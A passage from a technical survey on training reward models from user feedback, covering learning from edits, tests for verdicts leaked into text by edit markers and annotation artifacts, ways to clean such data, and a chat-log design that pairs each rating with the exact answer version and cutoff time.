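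*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework called PRELUDE for this problem. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured reward overoptimization.) After each substantial edit, the paper's method, CIPHER, has a language model write a short description of the preference that might explain it, such as "bullet points". When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and adds the preferences inferred from them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

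In the tests, GPT-4 played a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. For example, the user wanted bullet points in summaries of Wikipedia pages and playful language for young children in summaries of news articles. The assistant was not told the type of each document. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an assistant that did not learn.

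Two simpler methods in the same study inferred a single preference from edits to all types of document. They reduced editing of emails by 14% and 21% but increased editing of summaries by 20% and 35%. The 35% increase varied widely between runs. So learning from edits without considering the type of document could be worse than ignoring them. Gao and colleagues suggest that one general preference pushes the model too far toward a style that is wrong for most documents.

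This evidence comes mainly from a simulated user whose edits were meant to satisfy a fixed preference. In a small check, three people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers had assigned. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference in the prompt. Misra and colleagues tested their methods on adapted versions of the same two tasks, again with simulated users, and found that combining several ways of learning from edits worked better than using only one.

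Programmers leave a similar record when they keep or rewrite code from an AI agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Of the agents' code, 59% survived into the users' commits, the versions saved to a project's history. Survival is an imperfect measure of quality, because a developer may delete a working test script after using it or drop a feature after a change of plan. Users also pushed back in half of all turns, so some of the surviving code was probably a second attempt.

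Survival doesn't prove that code is good, either. Baumann and colleagues found that code written by agents introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by people. A developer who hasn't noticed a vulnerability has no reason to fix it, so a reward model trained on survival would count the vulnerable code as a success. As with emails, a rewrite is most useful as a target when the agent had access to the reason for it. An agent with access to the project could have renamed a variable to match the rest of the code, but it couldn't have known about a new name chosen in a meeting.

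## Testing a dataset for leaked verdicts

Some tests for leaked verdicts need only the stored texts and their labels. Others need records that most datasets lack, such as the original wording of an edited post. In rough order of cost, the main ones are:

| Test | What it needs | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count markers by label | Final texts, labels, a list of phrases | How far each phrase shifts the odds | Silent edits, phrases not on the list |
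| Read the word weights of a simple classifier | Final texts, labels | Words that go with one verdict | Clues spread over many ordinary words |
| Train a classifier on the suspect span alone | A rule for cutting out the span | How well the span predicts the verdict | Clues that only make sense with the rest of the text |
| Remove or insert the span | A retrained model, or a finished reward model | A change in accuracy or in reward | Traces outside the span |
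| Compare original and final versions | A revision history | The information that the final text adds | Whether the edit improved the text |
| Split accuracy by time from posting to last edit | Edit times, many edited texts | Whether late edits make verdicts easier to predict | Other differences between early and late edits |

### Markers and word weights

The easiest test is a count, like the earlier one of edit markers in Reddit stories. If the data come from several forums, counting each one separately is safer. Suppose 80% of the posts in one forum are popular and 10% have an edit marker, while in an equally large forum 20% are popular and 1% have a marker. Even if markers are unrelated to popularity within each forum, about 75% of the marked posts in the combined data will be popular.

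The list of phrases can also come from the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for giveaway words in a dataset about logical inference by ranking words according to

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

They first added 100 to every count, which keeps very rare words from topping the list but can also hide a leak. For example, a phrase that occurs in 40 popular posts and 4 unpopular ones has a ratio of 10, but after the addition the counts are 140 and 104, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

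*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) measures how strongly a word gives away a label by the share of the word's occurrences that have that label. By that measure, a word that occurs once is always a perfect giveaway. Requiring ten occurrences only partly fixes this, because among 100,000 phrases that occur ten times each and are unrelated to the verdict, about 200 would still appear with only one verdict by chance.

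A simple classifier weighs all the words together, so it can find markers that nobody thought to list. But the words it weights most heavily may not look like markers. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined datasets for a different task, in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and identifies the step that went wrong. In one dataset, a classifier that scored each step using only that step's words picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. Its largest weights were on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Deleting more conspicuous phrases that recurred in the faulty steps, such as "repetitive loop", lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%.

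A classifier based on short sequences of characters can also pick up punctuation and formatting. In a set of cartoon captions from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with about 0.57 for one based on words. The difference came from punctuation that the magazine's editors had tidied in the captions they chose. These edits followed the verdict but were unmarked, so a search for "EDIT:" would not have found them.

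### Classifiers that see only part of the input

Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) made the span-only test standard practice. An NLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large NLI dataset, and it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

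Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, and on six their classifier clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, it scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published system that used them scored 80.6%.

In SNLI, as in an edited forum post, the label came first and shaped the text. Crowd workers had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they took shortcuts, such as using "nobody" or "no" to produce a contradiction. Language models seem to take shortcuts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on hypotheses written by language models, and many labels can still be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

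For feedback data, the span of text used as partial input might be whatever follows "EDIT:", the user's next message, or the opening sentence of a regenerated answer. Texts without the span get an empty input. Some of the classifier's success will therefore come from whether the span is present, so repeating the test on only the texts that have one is useful. If the classifier still predicts the verdict, the wording of the span also reveals it.

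A dataset can leak verdicts even when a classifier fails to detect the leak. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The label depended on the combination, so a model could predict it from the two words together but not from either one alone. They also found a milder case in the real SNLI data, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the noun looks useless to a person.

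Chat logs can contain such a combination without anyone planting it. In the earlier example from Chatbot Arena, the user's reply "no, it's about 42" went to both models, so a classifier given only that reply can do no better than chance. Combined with the two answers, 42 and 16, the reply identifies 16 as the wrong one.

The partial-input classifier also helps to test a full model. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best full model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. One could similarly divide the pairs of Reddit stories into those where only the winning story has an edit marker and those where only the losing story does. A reward model that relies on the marker should do worse on the second group, although it might also do worse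 there because losing stories that attract edits are better written than most losing stories.

### Removing a marker and inserting one

In a removal test, a researcher deletes the marker from every text, trains a new model, and checks whether it predicts the recorded verdicts less accurately than a model trained on the original texts. The result depends on how markers and verdicts are correlated in the dataset, so removal tests what the data contain. If accuracy falls, the marker carried information that the rest of the text lacked. If accuracy doesn't fall, the marker may be harmless or too rare to affect average accuracy, or the model may be using the same information from another feature, such as the length of the text.

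Insertion tests a trained reward model and requires no verdicts. The researcher adds a line such as "EDIT: thanks for the gold!" to texts that nobody has edited and records how much each score changes. Since nobody reacted to these texts and the line is the only change, a higher score can come only from what the reward model has learned about such lines.

The two tests can disagree because insertion is much more sensitive than removal. By the earlier calculation, removing the edit markers from the Reddit stories would change the AUC by about 0.0005, a tenth of the standard error. Insertion compares the scores of the same text with and without the marker. If the marker changes the score by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between texts, then 100 texts give a standard error of 0.08, and the effect is about six standard errors.

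Xu and Gao's study shows why finding a clue in the data doesn't prove that a particular model uses it. In 310 of their 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, a by-product of how the dataset's builders had introduced the errors, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps and left the error where it was, models they had trained on the dataset's labels lost between 31 and 99 percentage points of accuracy. Off-the-shelf models lost at most 9 points, the same as a classifier given no information about where the reasoning stopped. Reward models more closely resemble the first group because developers train them on a dataset's verdicts.

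The trained models rarely moved their answer to the new last step and mostly chose other wrong steps. A researcher who checked only whether the answers followed the clue would have missed how much the models depended on it.

An inserted line also makes a text longer and perhaps odder, so the researcher should insert a neutral line of the same length into another copy and compare the two. Changes that require rewriting need more care. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o adds a suspected bias to an answer with as little rewriting as possible, and a second, independent call to GPT-4o checks the result. *RATE* (2024), a method for estimating how much an attribute affects reward, uses rewrites of rewrites as a check. If a model removes the thanks from a post and then puts them back, the score should return to its original value, and if it doesn't, the rewriting has changed something else.

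People may like some of these changes too, so a rise in reward isn't always a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each feature they tested, and used the human preference rate as the target for the reward model. With 100 pairs, that target has a 95% margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

### What the final text adds to the original

If a site keeps its revision history, a researcher can compare the first and last versions of the same posts. The conditional mutual information $I(X_1;Y \mid X_0)$ introduced earlier is the ideal measure of what the final text adds about the score, but nobody can calculate it for real prose. It also counts information that no model could use, since encrypting a post leaves its mutual information with the score unchanged.

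Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, work with a measure that avoids both problems by counting only what a chosen family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. They define the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ as the average loss of the best model in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

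Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The usable information is the amount by which the input reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The natural family of models to use when testing a dataset for leaked verdicts is the reward model's own architecture, because a clue that the reward model can't detect doesn't harm it.

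The conditional form comes from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, and measures what the final version adds for a model that already has the original:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X_1 \to Y \mid X_0) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X_0) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X_0, X_1)$$

To estimate how much information a post's final text adds about the verdict, the researcher trains one model to predict the verdict from the original text and another to predict it from the original and final texts joined together. Each model's loss is the average, over held-out posts, of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual verdict. The estimate is the first model's loss minus the second's, so if the losses are 0.90 and 0.87 bits, the final text adds 0.03 bits.

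The simpler method of training one model on the originals and another on the final texts, then subtracting their results, can give the wrong answer. Suppose some authors delete an insult and others add thanks. The final texts have lost one clue and gained another, so the difference could be zero or even negative. Hewitt and colleagues had the same problem when they measured how much information about parts of speech a language model's layers contain. Subtraction showed that one layer added 0.16 bits to the information in the words alone. When they gave the second model both the words and the layer, the figure was 0.20 bits.

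Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional measure to a dataset of offensive posts. The full text contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of 50 possibly offensive words contained 0.490. These words added 0.482 bits for a model that had the sentiment of each post, so hardly any of their predictive power came from conveying negative sentiment.

The average can be tiny when a leak is rare. In the Reddit stories, an edit marker raises the probability of a high score from 50% to 62%, which is worth 0.32 bits for a high-scoring story that has one. Averaged over all the stories, the great majority of which have no marker, it is worth only 0.0011 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore also calculate the measure for individual examples. A researcher can do the same with the conditional form, sort the posts by how much the final version helped, and read the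 top ones.

As with mutual information, a positive result can come from edits that improved a post and so won it votes. A model given both versions can also detect whether a post was edited, which could help predict votes because popular posts may get more edits of every kind, including minor corrections. Repeating the test on only the edited posts removes that clue. Overfitting can also lower the estimate, because the measure penalizes confident wrong predictions. In the SNLI experiments, the estimates were lowest after ten rounds of training, though accuracy had declined only slightly.

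### Accuracy by edit time

Another test, if the dataset records edit times, is to compare posts last edited early with those last edited late. An author who changes a post within a minute has usually had no response yet, while one who returns the next day may know how it was received. If late edits leak verdicts, a model trained on the final texts should predict verdicts more accurately for posts whose last edit came late.

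Late edits may also occur on posts that are easier to judge. A second model, trained on the original versions, controls for this. If both models do better on late-edited posts, the posts are probably easier. If only the model trained on the final texts does better, the late edits are the likelier explanation, though an edit can improve a post as well as announce the verdict. Each group has to be fairly large, since an AUC of about 0.79 has a standard error of 0.02 with 500 posts.

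Few datasets can support either test. The documentation of the Stanford dataset, for example, lists each comment's creation time and score but no edit time or earlier version.

### Announcement or improvement

A researcher can separate edits that only announce the audience's reaction from edits that improve the text by showing the original and final versions, in random order, to raters who know nothing about the votes and asking which is better. The raters should choose the final version about half the time if the edit is only an announcement, or less often if they find it annoying, and more often if the edit is a real correction. If the raters are indifferent but the reward model strongly prefers the final version, the model has probably learned to reward signs of popularity.

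The researcher has to remove the word "EDIT:" from the raters' copy because it would show them which version came last. If an edit both corrects the text and thanks readers, the researcher also needs a third version that keeps the correction but leaves out the thanks. Comparing this version with the original measures the improvement, and comparing it with the final text measures the effect of the thanks.

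The raters must also be able to notice the improvement. Someone who can't program may see no difference between code that crashes on an empty list and code that doesn't, so it is better to run both versions. An easier way to sort edits is to ask only whether the two texts make the same claims. Xu and Gao used this kind of check on passages that a language model had paraphrased, and people judged 56 of 60 pairs equivalent and the other four slightly different.

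### An audit with planted marks

The most detailed published audit of found verdicts is in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. It doesn't examine a dataset as a whole. The researchers had language models propose criteria that might explain people's votes, such as whether a joke misdirects the reader, and then tested whether each criterion measured quality or something incidental. The audit has three main parts:

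- *Channel tests* look at what a criterion responds to. In one, the researchers scramble the words of every text. A criterion that is meant to measure comic timing should stop working, and if it still predicts votes, it is probably responding to vocabulary or length. In another, they train a classifier on character sequences and check whether the criterion's scores resemble the classifier's.
- *Path tests* hold a suspected cause constant. If a criterion predicts votes over the whole dataset but not among jokes from the same period, it was probably tracking the period.
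- *Model adjudication* asks a language model whether the criterion measures the quality of the work or the way the text was captured, selected or presented. A second model settles disagreements.

The researchers treat the last step as a judgment that statistics can't replace. For example, whether length is part of what makes a story good depends on what one means by a good story. The researchers used eight of the full plan's fourteen components for at least some of the paper's tasks and left three for later work.

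To check the audit, the researchers added the footnote mark mentioned earlier to the end of 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote two criteria that responded to the mark, disguising one as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". They also resampled the jokes so that popular ones tended to come from later years. The paper reports 100% accuracy in detecting these planted features.

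That figure applies to the audit as a whole, since individual tests missed some leaks. Scrambling the words moved the footnote mark away from the end of the joke, and the AUC of the planted criteria fell from about 0.70 to 0.51, which made them look like genuine measures of quality. For titles of code submissions, the character classifier's most predictive sequences left out a bot's merge notice, which appeared in only 85 of 141,644 titles. A test for listed phrases caught the notice, but that test can only find phrases someone has already listed. The appendix also records two rounds of a separate search for criteria in which both auditors missed a planted example.

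The statistical tests flagged only 6 of the 68 criteria that the researchers considered incidental, and the language model caught the other 62. The tests flagged none of the 112 criteria that the researchers considered genuine.

The planted mark was also much easier to find than a typical leak. It appeared in 35% of the jokes and carried about 0.13 bits of information about the verdict, about 120 times as much as the edit marker in the Reddit stories. Two of the three tests that flagged the mark also used the researchers' knowledge of what they had planted. One included the mark among the surface features that might explain a criterion, and the other compared marked jokes with marked jokes and unmarked jokes with unmarked ones. The third test, the character classifier, did not use that knowledge.

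The edit marker could never reach the path test's threshold. The test flags a criterion if holding the suspected cause constant lowers the AUC by more than 0.08. If a criterion responds only to a marker, holding that marker constant can't lower the AUC below 0.5, so the test can flag the criterion only if the marker's frequency differs between the two verdicts by more than 16 percentage points. The edit marker's frequency differs by 1.2 points.

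Planted leaks are more informative when they measure how much a test misses. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) did this for contamination in the usual sense, where a model has seen test questions during training. A common check for contamination is to reword the questions and see whether the model does worse. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on some of the questions, which raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The check measures only the difference, about 6 points. They estimate that it misses 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%).

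Researchers could likewise test an audit for leaked verdicts by planting marks at lower and lower rates and reporting the lowest rate at which the audit detects them. They would learn little from this about whether it can detect silent edits, which leave no fixed phrase. To test that, they could take Stack Overflow answers with full edit histories, use the edited versions of popular answers and the original versions of unpopular ones, and check whether the audit detects the difference.

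### A small worked audit

Suppose a researcher audits 20,000 forum answers, half of them popular, and inserts three kinds of line into unedited answers. (All the figures are invented.) The researcher decides in advance to tolerate a reward bonus of up to 0.1 points. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a 0.1-point bonus would multiply the odds of the line appearing in a policy's answers by 2.7. A line passes if the whole 95% interval for its effect on reward lies between -0.1 and 0.1, and fails if the whole interval lies above 0.1.

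| Added line | Popular answers with it | Unpopular answers with it | Effect of insertion on reward (95% interval) | Raters who preferred the final version | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| "Fixed a typo" | 210 | 204 | +0.01 (−0.04 to +0.06) | 51 of 100 | Pass |
| "Thanks for the award" | 150 | 12 | +1.90 (+1.85 to +1.95) | 47 of 100 | Fail |
| "Corrected, see comments" | 620 | 390 | +0.20 (−0.02 to +0.42) | 71 of 100 | Unclear |

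The typo note is about equally common with both verdicts and doesn't affect the reward model's score. The award line is the rarest of the three but raises the score by far the most, even though raters find the answers that contain it no better.

The correction note is harder to judge. Raters prefer the corrected answers, so the corrections may well have earned some of those answers' votes, and the note's higher frequency among popular answers is not a problem in itself. The insertion test added the note without any correction, so a bonus in that test would be a mistake. But each note had to fit the comments under a particular answer, so the researcher wrote only 50, compared with 1,000 insertions for each of the other lines. With so few notes, the interval includes both zero and a bonus four times the tolerable size. Another 950 notes would narrow it to about 0.05 points either side of the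 estimate.

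## Cleaning the data and logging it by time

A developer who finds a leak such as the award line during an audit can repair the data in five main ways. The table compares them on the 96,080 Reddit stories, assuming that each of the 2,305 edit markers is in a different story.

| Repair | Stories lost | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|
| Strip markers by pattern | 0 | Misses silent edits |
| Drop stories with a marker | 2,305 | Biases the sample |
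| Match marked stories with marked ones | 1,146 | Markers can still differ in wording |
| Subtract the marker's effect from the reward | 0 | The effect varies between texts |
| Restore the first version | All those without an early copy | Voters may have judged a later version |

### Stripping markers and dropping edited texts

Stripping audience reactions from the text is easy, but it needs a safeguard because it can also delete useful content, such as corrected code that follows an "EDIT:". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* used a safeguard when cutting authors' biographies from the ends of short stories. Its code undid any cut that would have left fewer than 200 characters of a text that had more than 400.

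Stripping can also remove features that a reward model should learn. In the cartoon captions that editors had tidied, a first round of cleaning missed 24 kinds of character, such as semicolons and emoji, that never appeared in the captions the editors chose. The researchers then put everything in lower case, deleted all but a few punctuation marks, and removed end punctuation. This left a classifier based on characters doing no better than one based on words, but a reward model trained on such text could learn nothing about capital letters.

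Pattern matching finds only the edits that authors announce, which seem to be a minority on Stack Overflow. Removing the announcements also doesn't solve the problem of edits that improve a post, because the corrected code still carries votes from people who saw the earlier version crash.

Dropping every edited text removes silent edits too, if the site records which posts have changed. On Stack Overflow this would remove more than a third of posts, and not at random. Suppose 40% of popular answers and 20% of unpopular ones include a worked example. A model that scored answers by their log-odds of popularity would give a worked example a bonus of 0.98 points. Now suppose authors edit half of the popular answers with a worked example, because these draw the most comments, and a tenth of all other answers. After the developer drops the edited answers, 27% of the remaining popular answers have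 a worked example, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones, and the bonus falls to 0.39.

The bias arises because editing depends on both popularity and content. If authors edited popular answers more often, regardless of content, dropping edited answers would leave fewer popular answers but wouldn't change the bonus.

A developer can lose less data by dropping only posts whose last edit came after the first comment. Some early votes may still have influenced edits in the remaining posts.

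### Matching and subtracting

Matching keeps most edited texts but compares them only with each other. A developer can pair all 866 marked low-scoring Reddit stories with marked high-scoring ones, and form another 46,601 pairs in which neither story has a marker. The presence of a marker then no longer helps to predict the winner. This leaves 1,146 stories without a partner, about half as many as dropping would remove.

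The wording of the markers can still reveal the winner, for example if one story in a pair ends "EDIT: wow, front page!" and the other ends "EDIT: fixed a typo". Matching on more characteristics would help, but it discards more texts. For serialized novels on RoyalRoad, the researchers balanced the successful and unsuccessful ones by topic, which reduced the set from 2,404 to 2,044, and then by the period of the archived copy, which reduced it to 1,274.

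Subtraction leaves the data alone and corrects the reward model's output. Let $b$ be the marker's average bonus, measured by inserting it into unedited texts, and let $m(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ contains the marker and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - b\,m(y)$$

This correction removes the average bonus, but the marker may be worth 0.3 points in one story and 0.7 in another. Suppose the bonus is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and unrelated to the rest of the reward. In the optimal policy for KL coefficient $\lambda$, the remaining variation still multiplies the marker's odds by $e^{s^2/(2\lambda^2)}$. With $s = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 7.4, so the marker would go from 0.1% of stories to 0.7%. Without the correction, an average bonus of 0.51 would put it in 55% of stories.

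The developer can avoid this variation by having the reward model score a copy of each answer with the marker removed. Adding the marker then doesn't increase the policy's reward in any story. But training can still favor wordings that the removal pattern doesn't match.

### Pairing votes with versions

Restoring the first version of a text removes announcing, improving and silent edits. But if people voted on a later version, this pairs the original text with a score they gave to the edited one.

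Suppose a programmer posts an answer on March 2 with code that crashes on an empty list. A commenter points this out, and the programmer fixes the code on March 4. The votes come in as follows:

| Date of vote | Code on the page | Upvotes | Downvotes | Share of upvotes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2–3 | Crashes | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| March 4 | Crashes, then fixed | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| March 5–31 | Fixed | 27 | 1 | 96% |
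| Whole month | | 32 | 8 | 80% |

Pairing the original text with the final score would give the crashing code 80% approval, though people who saw only that version gave it 25%. Pairing the final text with the final score is less wrong, but it still gives the fixed code 80% when 96% would be fairer.

The remedy is to pair each vote with the version that was visible when the voter cast it. If version $k$ was on the page from time $t_k$ until $t_{k+1}$, and vote $i$ has value $v_i$ (+1 or −1) and time $\tau_i$, the score of that version is

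$$s_k = \sum_{i:\; t_k \le \tau_i < t_{k+1}} v_i$$

The crashing code then has a score of −4 and the fixed code a score of +26. If the data include only the date of each vote, the developer has to discard the four votes from March 4. Splitting the votes also makes each score less certain. With eight votes, the 95% interval for the crashing code's approval runs from 3% to 65%.

Pairing votes with versions fixes the mismatch but doesn't remove announcing edits. Suppose the programmer adds "EDIT: thanks for all the upvotes!" on March 20. Later voters see this line, but it still leaks the earlier votes. Since the line doesn't change the substance, the developer can leave it out and count the later votes toward the March 4 version.

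Herding can distort the later votes too, because people can see the running score. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, correct for this using sequences of votes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In their model, the log-odds that a vote is positive are

$$q + aR + cL + \frac{d}{1+D}$$

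where $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ the share of positive votes so far, $L$ the answer's relative length and $D$ its rank on the page. The model learns $q$ and the coefficients $a$, $c$ and $d$ from the votes. The researchers then estimate how people would have voted if every answer had had the same rank and the same earlier votes. The resulting rankings agreed better with GPT-4o's judgments of quality than the site's own rankings did.

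Their method assumes that an answer's text stays the same, so it would count votes for the crashing code and the fixed code toward one answer's quality. A developer could adapt it by giving each version its own $q$ and carrying the running score over to the next version.

### Where old versions survive

Stack Exchange comes closest to having the data this pairing needs. Its public data include each post's revisions with their times, but only the date of each vote. Most first edits on Stack Overflow come on the day of posting. For those posts, a vote from the first day could be for either version, while later votes are for an edited one. The data are therefore better for scoring corrected answers than original ones.

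*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) documents an archive of 5.6 billion comments and 652 million posts. Each comment has one text, one score, the time it was posted, the time it was collected (`retrieved_on`), and either an edit time or "false". The documented fields don't include earlier versions of the text or individual votes. The score is also approximate, because Reddit slightly alters the scores it displays to hinder spam bots.

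Some sources other than Pushshift also lack individual votes. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), a study of Reddit users' behavior, explains that Reddit's data interface gives only vote totals. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a newer dataset about content moderation, has an edit time and a single overall score for each comment.

The text and score in a Pushshift record are what Reddit showed when Pushshift collected it. A record collected soon after posting has nearly the original text but few votes, while one collected years later has a settled score but also includes all the edits. Pushshift began collecting in 2015 and added older material going back to 2005, so many of its records of early posts must have been collected years after posting. Researchers can check when a record was collected in its `retrieved_on` field.

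Later datasets may leave out even these times. *OP Reddit Post*, a collection of 46.9 million posts and comments from drug forums, warns that its scores date from the time of archiving, but it has no column for that time or for edit times.

A developer who collects new data can save each comment more than once. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes this method for studying moderation. The researchers saved comments as people posted them, requested each one again after 24 hours, and recovered the text of removed comments from the first copy.

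With more frequent copies, a developer could also estimate when people voted. If a comment's score is 12 just before an edit and 90 a week later, the first version earned about 12 points and the edited version about 78. Small differences would mean little because Reddit alters the scores.

It is too late to make early copies of old comments. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) presents a tool for following content over time, because text that moderators have removed is difficult or impossible to recover later.

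Web archives sometimes preserve early versions of text from other sites. The opening chapters of the RoyalRoad novels, for example, came from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the earliest capture of a chapter was unusable, the researchers tried up to two later ones. Even the earliest capture may already contain edits, and popular novels are more likely to have captures.

Using an archive for only some of the texts can create a new leak. The same researchers wanted to predict which longlisted stories a guest editor would choose for an annual top 50. At first they took the chosen stories from live websites where possible and the others from the Wayback Machine. Traces of the source alone predicted the editor's choice with an AUC of 0.90. Taking every story from the archive lowered this to 0.50, but the share of chosen stories they could recover fell from about 66% to 45%.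 A developer who restored the first versions of only the popular posts would risk a similar leak.

Restoring old text can also harm privacy. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* points out that Redditors discuss sensitive topics such as their health and relationships. Some later delete their posts, and an early copy may contain what the author wanted to remove. A developer can at least check that a post is still online before training on an old version of it.

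### A log for a chat product

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid most of these difficulties by recording versions and times itself. The log should add a new record for every change and leave the old records as they were. A workable design has these parts:

| Part of the log | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Message version | An ID for the version, an ID for the message, the author, the full text and the time of completion |
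| Parent link | The ID of the exact version that this message follows |
| Screen | The versions the user could see, their positions and the times |
| Reaction | Its type, the version it concerns and the time |
| Verdict | The original rating or choice, the version or versions judged and the time |
| Observation cutoff | The moment after which nothing may enter the input for this verdict |

Parent links have to point to specific versions of messages, because users can edit their messages. Suppose a user asks for a plot, gets a red one, and edits the request to ask for blue. If the log keeps only the edited request, the red plot looks like a failure to follow instructions.

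The full text should include everything the model received, such as the hidden instruction behind a "More Concise" button. If the product keeps notes about its users, the log should also include the version of those notes that the model received. A later version might contain a note, such as "prefers metric units", that was added after a complaint and would reveal it.

The screen record helps match a user's rating to the right answer, for example when they could switch between two versions or click a button before an answer was complete. The reward model doesn't need this record as input.

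In the earlier log about miles and kilometers, suppose the chatbot finished its wrong answer, $a_1$, at 10:00:04 and its corrected answer, $a_2$, at 10:00:23. The user's messages are the question $u_1$, the complaint $u_2$ and the thanks $u_3$. The log produces two training rows:

| Version judged | Cutoff | Input the reward model may read | Label | Later messages to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
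| $a_1$ | 10:00:04 | $u_1, a_1$ | Negative, from the complaint at 10:00:15 | $u_2, a_2, u_3$ |
| $a_2$ | 10:00:23 | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2$ | Positive, from the thumbs-up at 10:00:33 | $u_3$ |

The reward model reads only the text in the third column, and training compares its output with the label. The cutoff is the moment the chatbot finished the judged answer. If the developer used the time of the verdict instead, the second row would include the user's thanks, which came two seconds before the thumbs-up.

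A cutoff alone is not enough when a conversation has branches. After a retry, the old answer predates the new one and so passes the time test, even if the model never received it. The input for a judged version $v$ should therefore be

$$x(v) = \{\, w \in A(v) : \tau(w) \le c(v) \,\}$$

where $A(v)$ contains $v$ and everything above it in the chain of parent links, $\tau(w)$ is the time of version $w$, and $c(v)$ is the cutoff. In a sound log the time test never excludes anything from this chain, because parents are older than their replies. If it does exclude something, the log has a wrong link or someone has overwritten an old version.

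All timestamps should come from the same clock. Althoff and colleagues warn that one of the two timestamps in their pizza data is supposed to be in the requester's time zone but usually isn't. Edits and the comments that prompt them are often only minutes apart, so an error of several hours could easily reverse their order. A server can also number events as they arrive, which records the order of events within the same second.

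The final safeguard is an automatic check for data from after the cutoff. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* required every input document in its datasets of tribunal decisions to predate the decision, and dropped and logged any violations. It also kept the original outcome alongside the simplified label. A chat company could add a stricter test by copying the log, replacing everything after each cutoff with random text, and rebuilding the training rows. If any input changes, it includes data from after the cutoff.

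## Training on the reaction deliberately

A strict cutoff in the log keeps "that's wrong" out of the reward model's input, so the reaction serves only to give the answer of 16 kilometers a bad mark. This prevents the leak but discards most of what the user wrote. The complaint "I said YES or NO only" identifies the instruction the answer broke and implies which words broke it, but a bad mark records neither.

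Several research groups therefore argue that developers should train on the content of the reaction. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a single score per answer as an information bottleneck. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared types of feedback on reasoning problems. A model that learned from a step-by-step critique of its own attempts scored 16.11 percentage points higher than one that learned only whether each attempt was right, and 5.27 points higher than one that learned from a correct solution. Another language model wrote the critiques, and users seldom give such thorough feedback.

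### Three uses of one complaint

Suppose the user in the miles and kilometers log had written "that's wrong, multiply, don't divide". A developer could use the message in three ways:

| Use | What the developer does with the complaint | Where it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Gives the answer 16 a bad mark | Nowhere, if the input ends at that answer |
| Context for a rewrite | Has a model read it and write a better answer to imitate or prefer | The rewrite's wording and content |
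| Context for a teacher | Shows it to a copy of the model, which then rates each word of the original answer | The teacher's preferences between words |

WildReward and Chai's retry model used reactions as labels. The other two uses put the reaction into a model's input on purpose, but not into the input of the model that will answer users.

### Rewriting with the complaint in view

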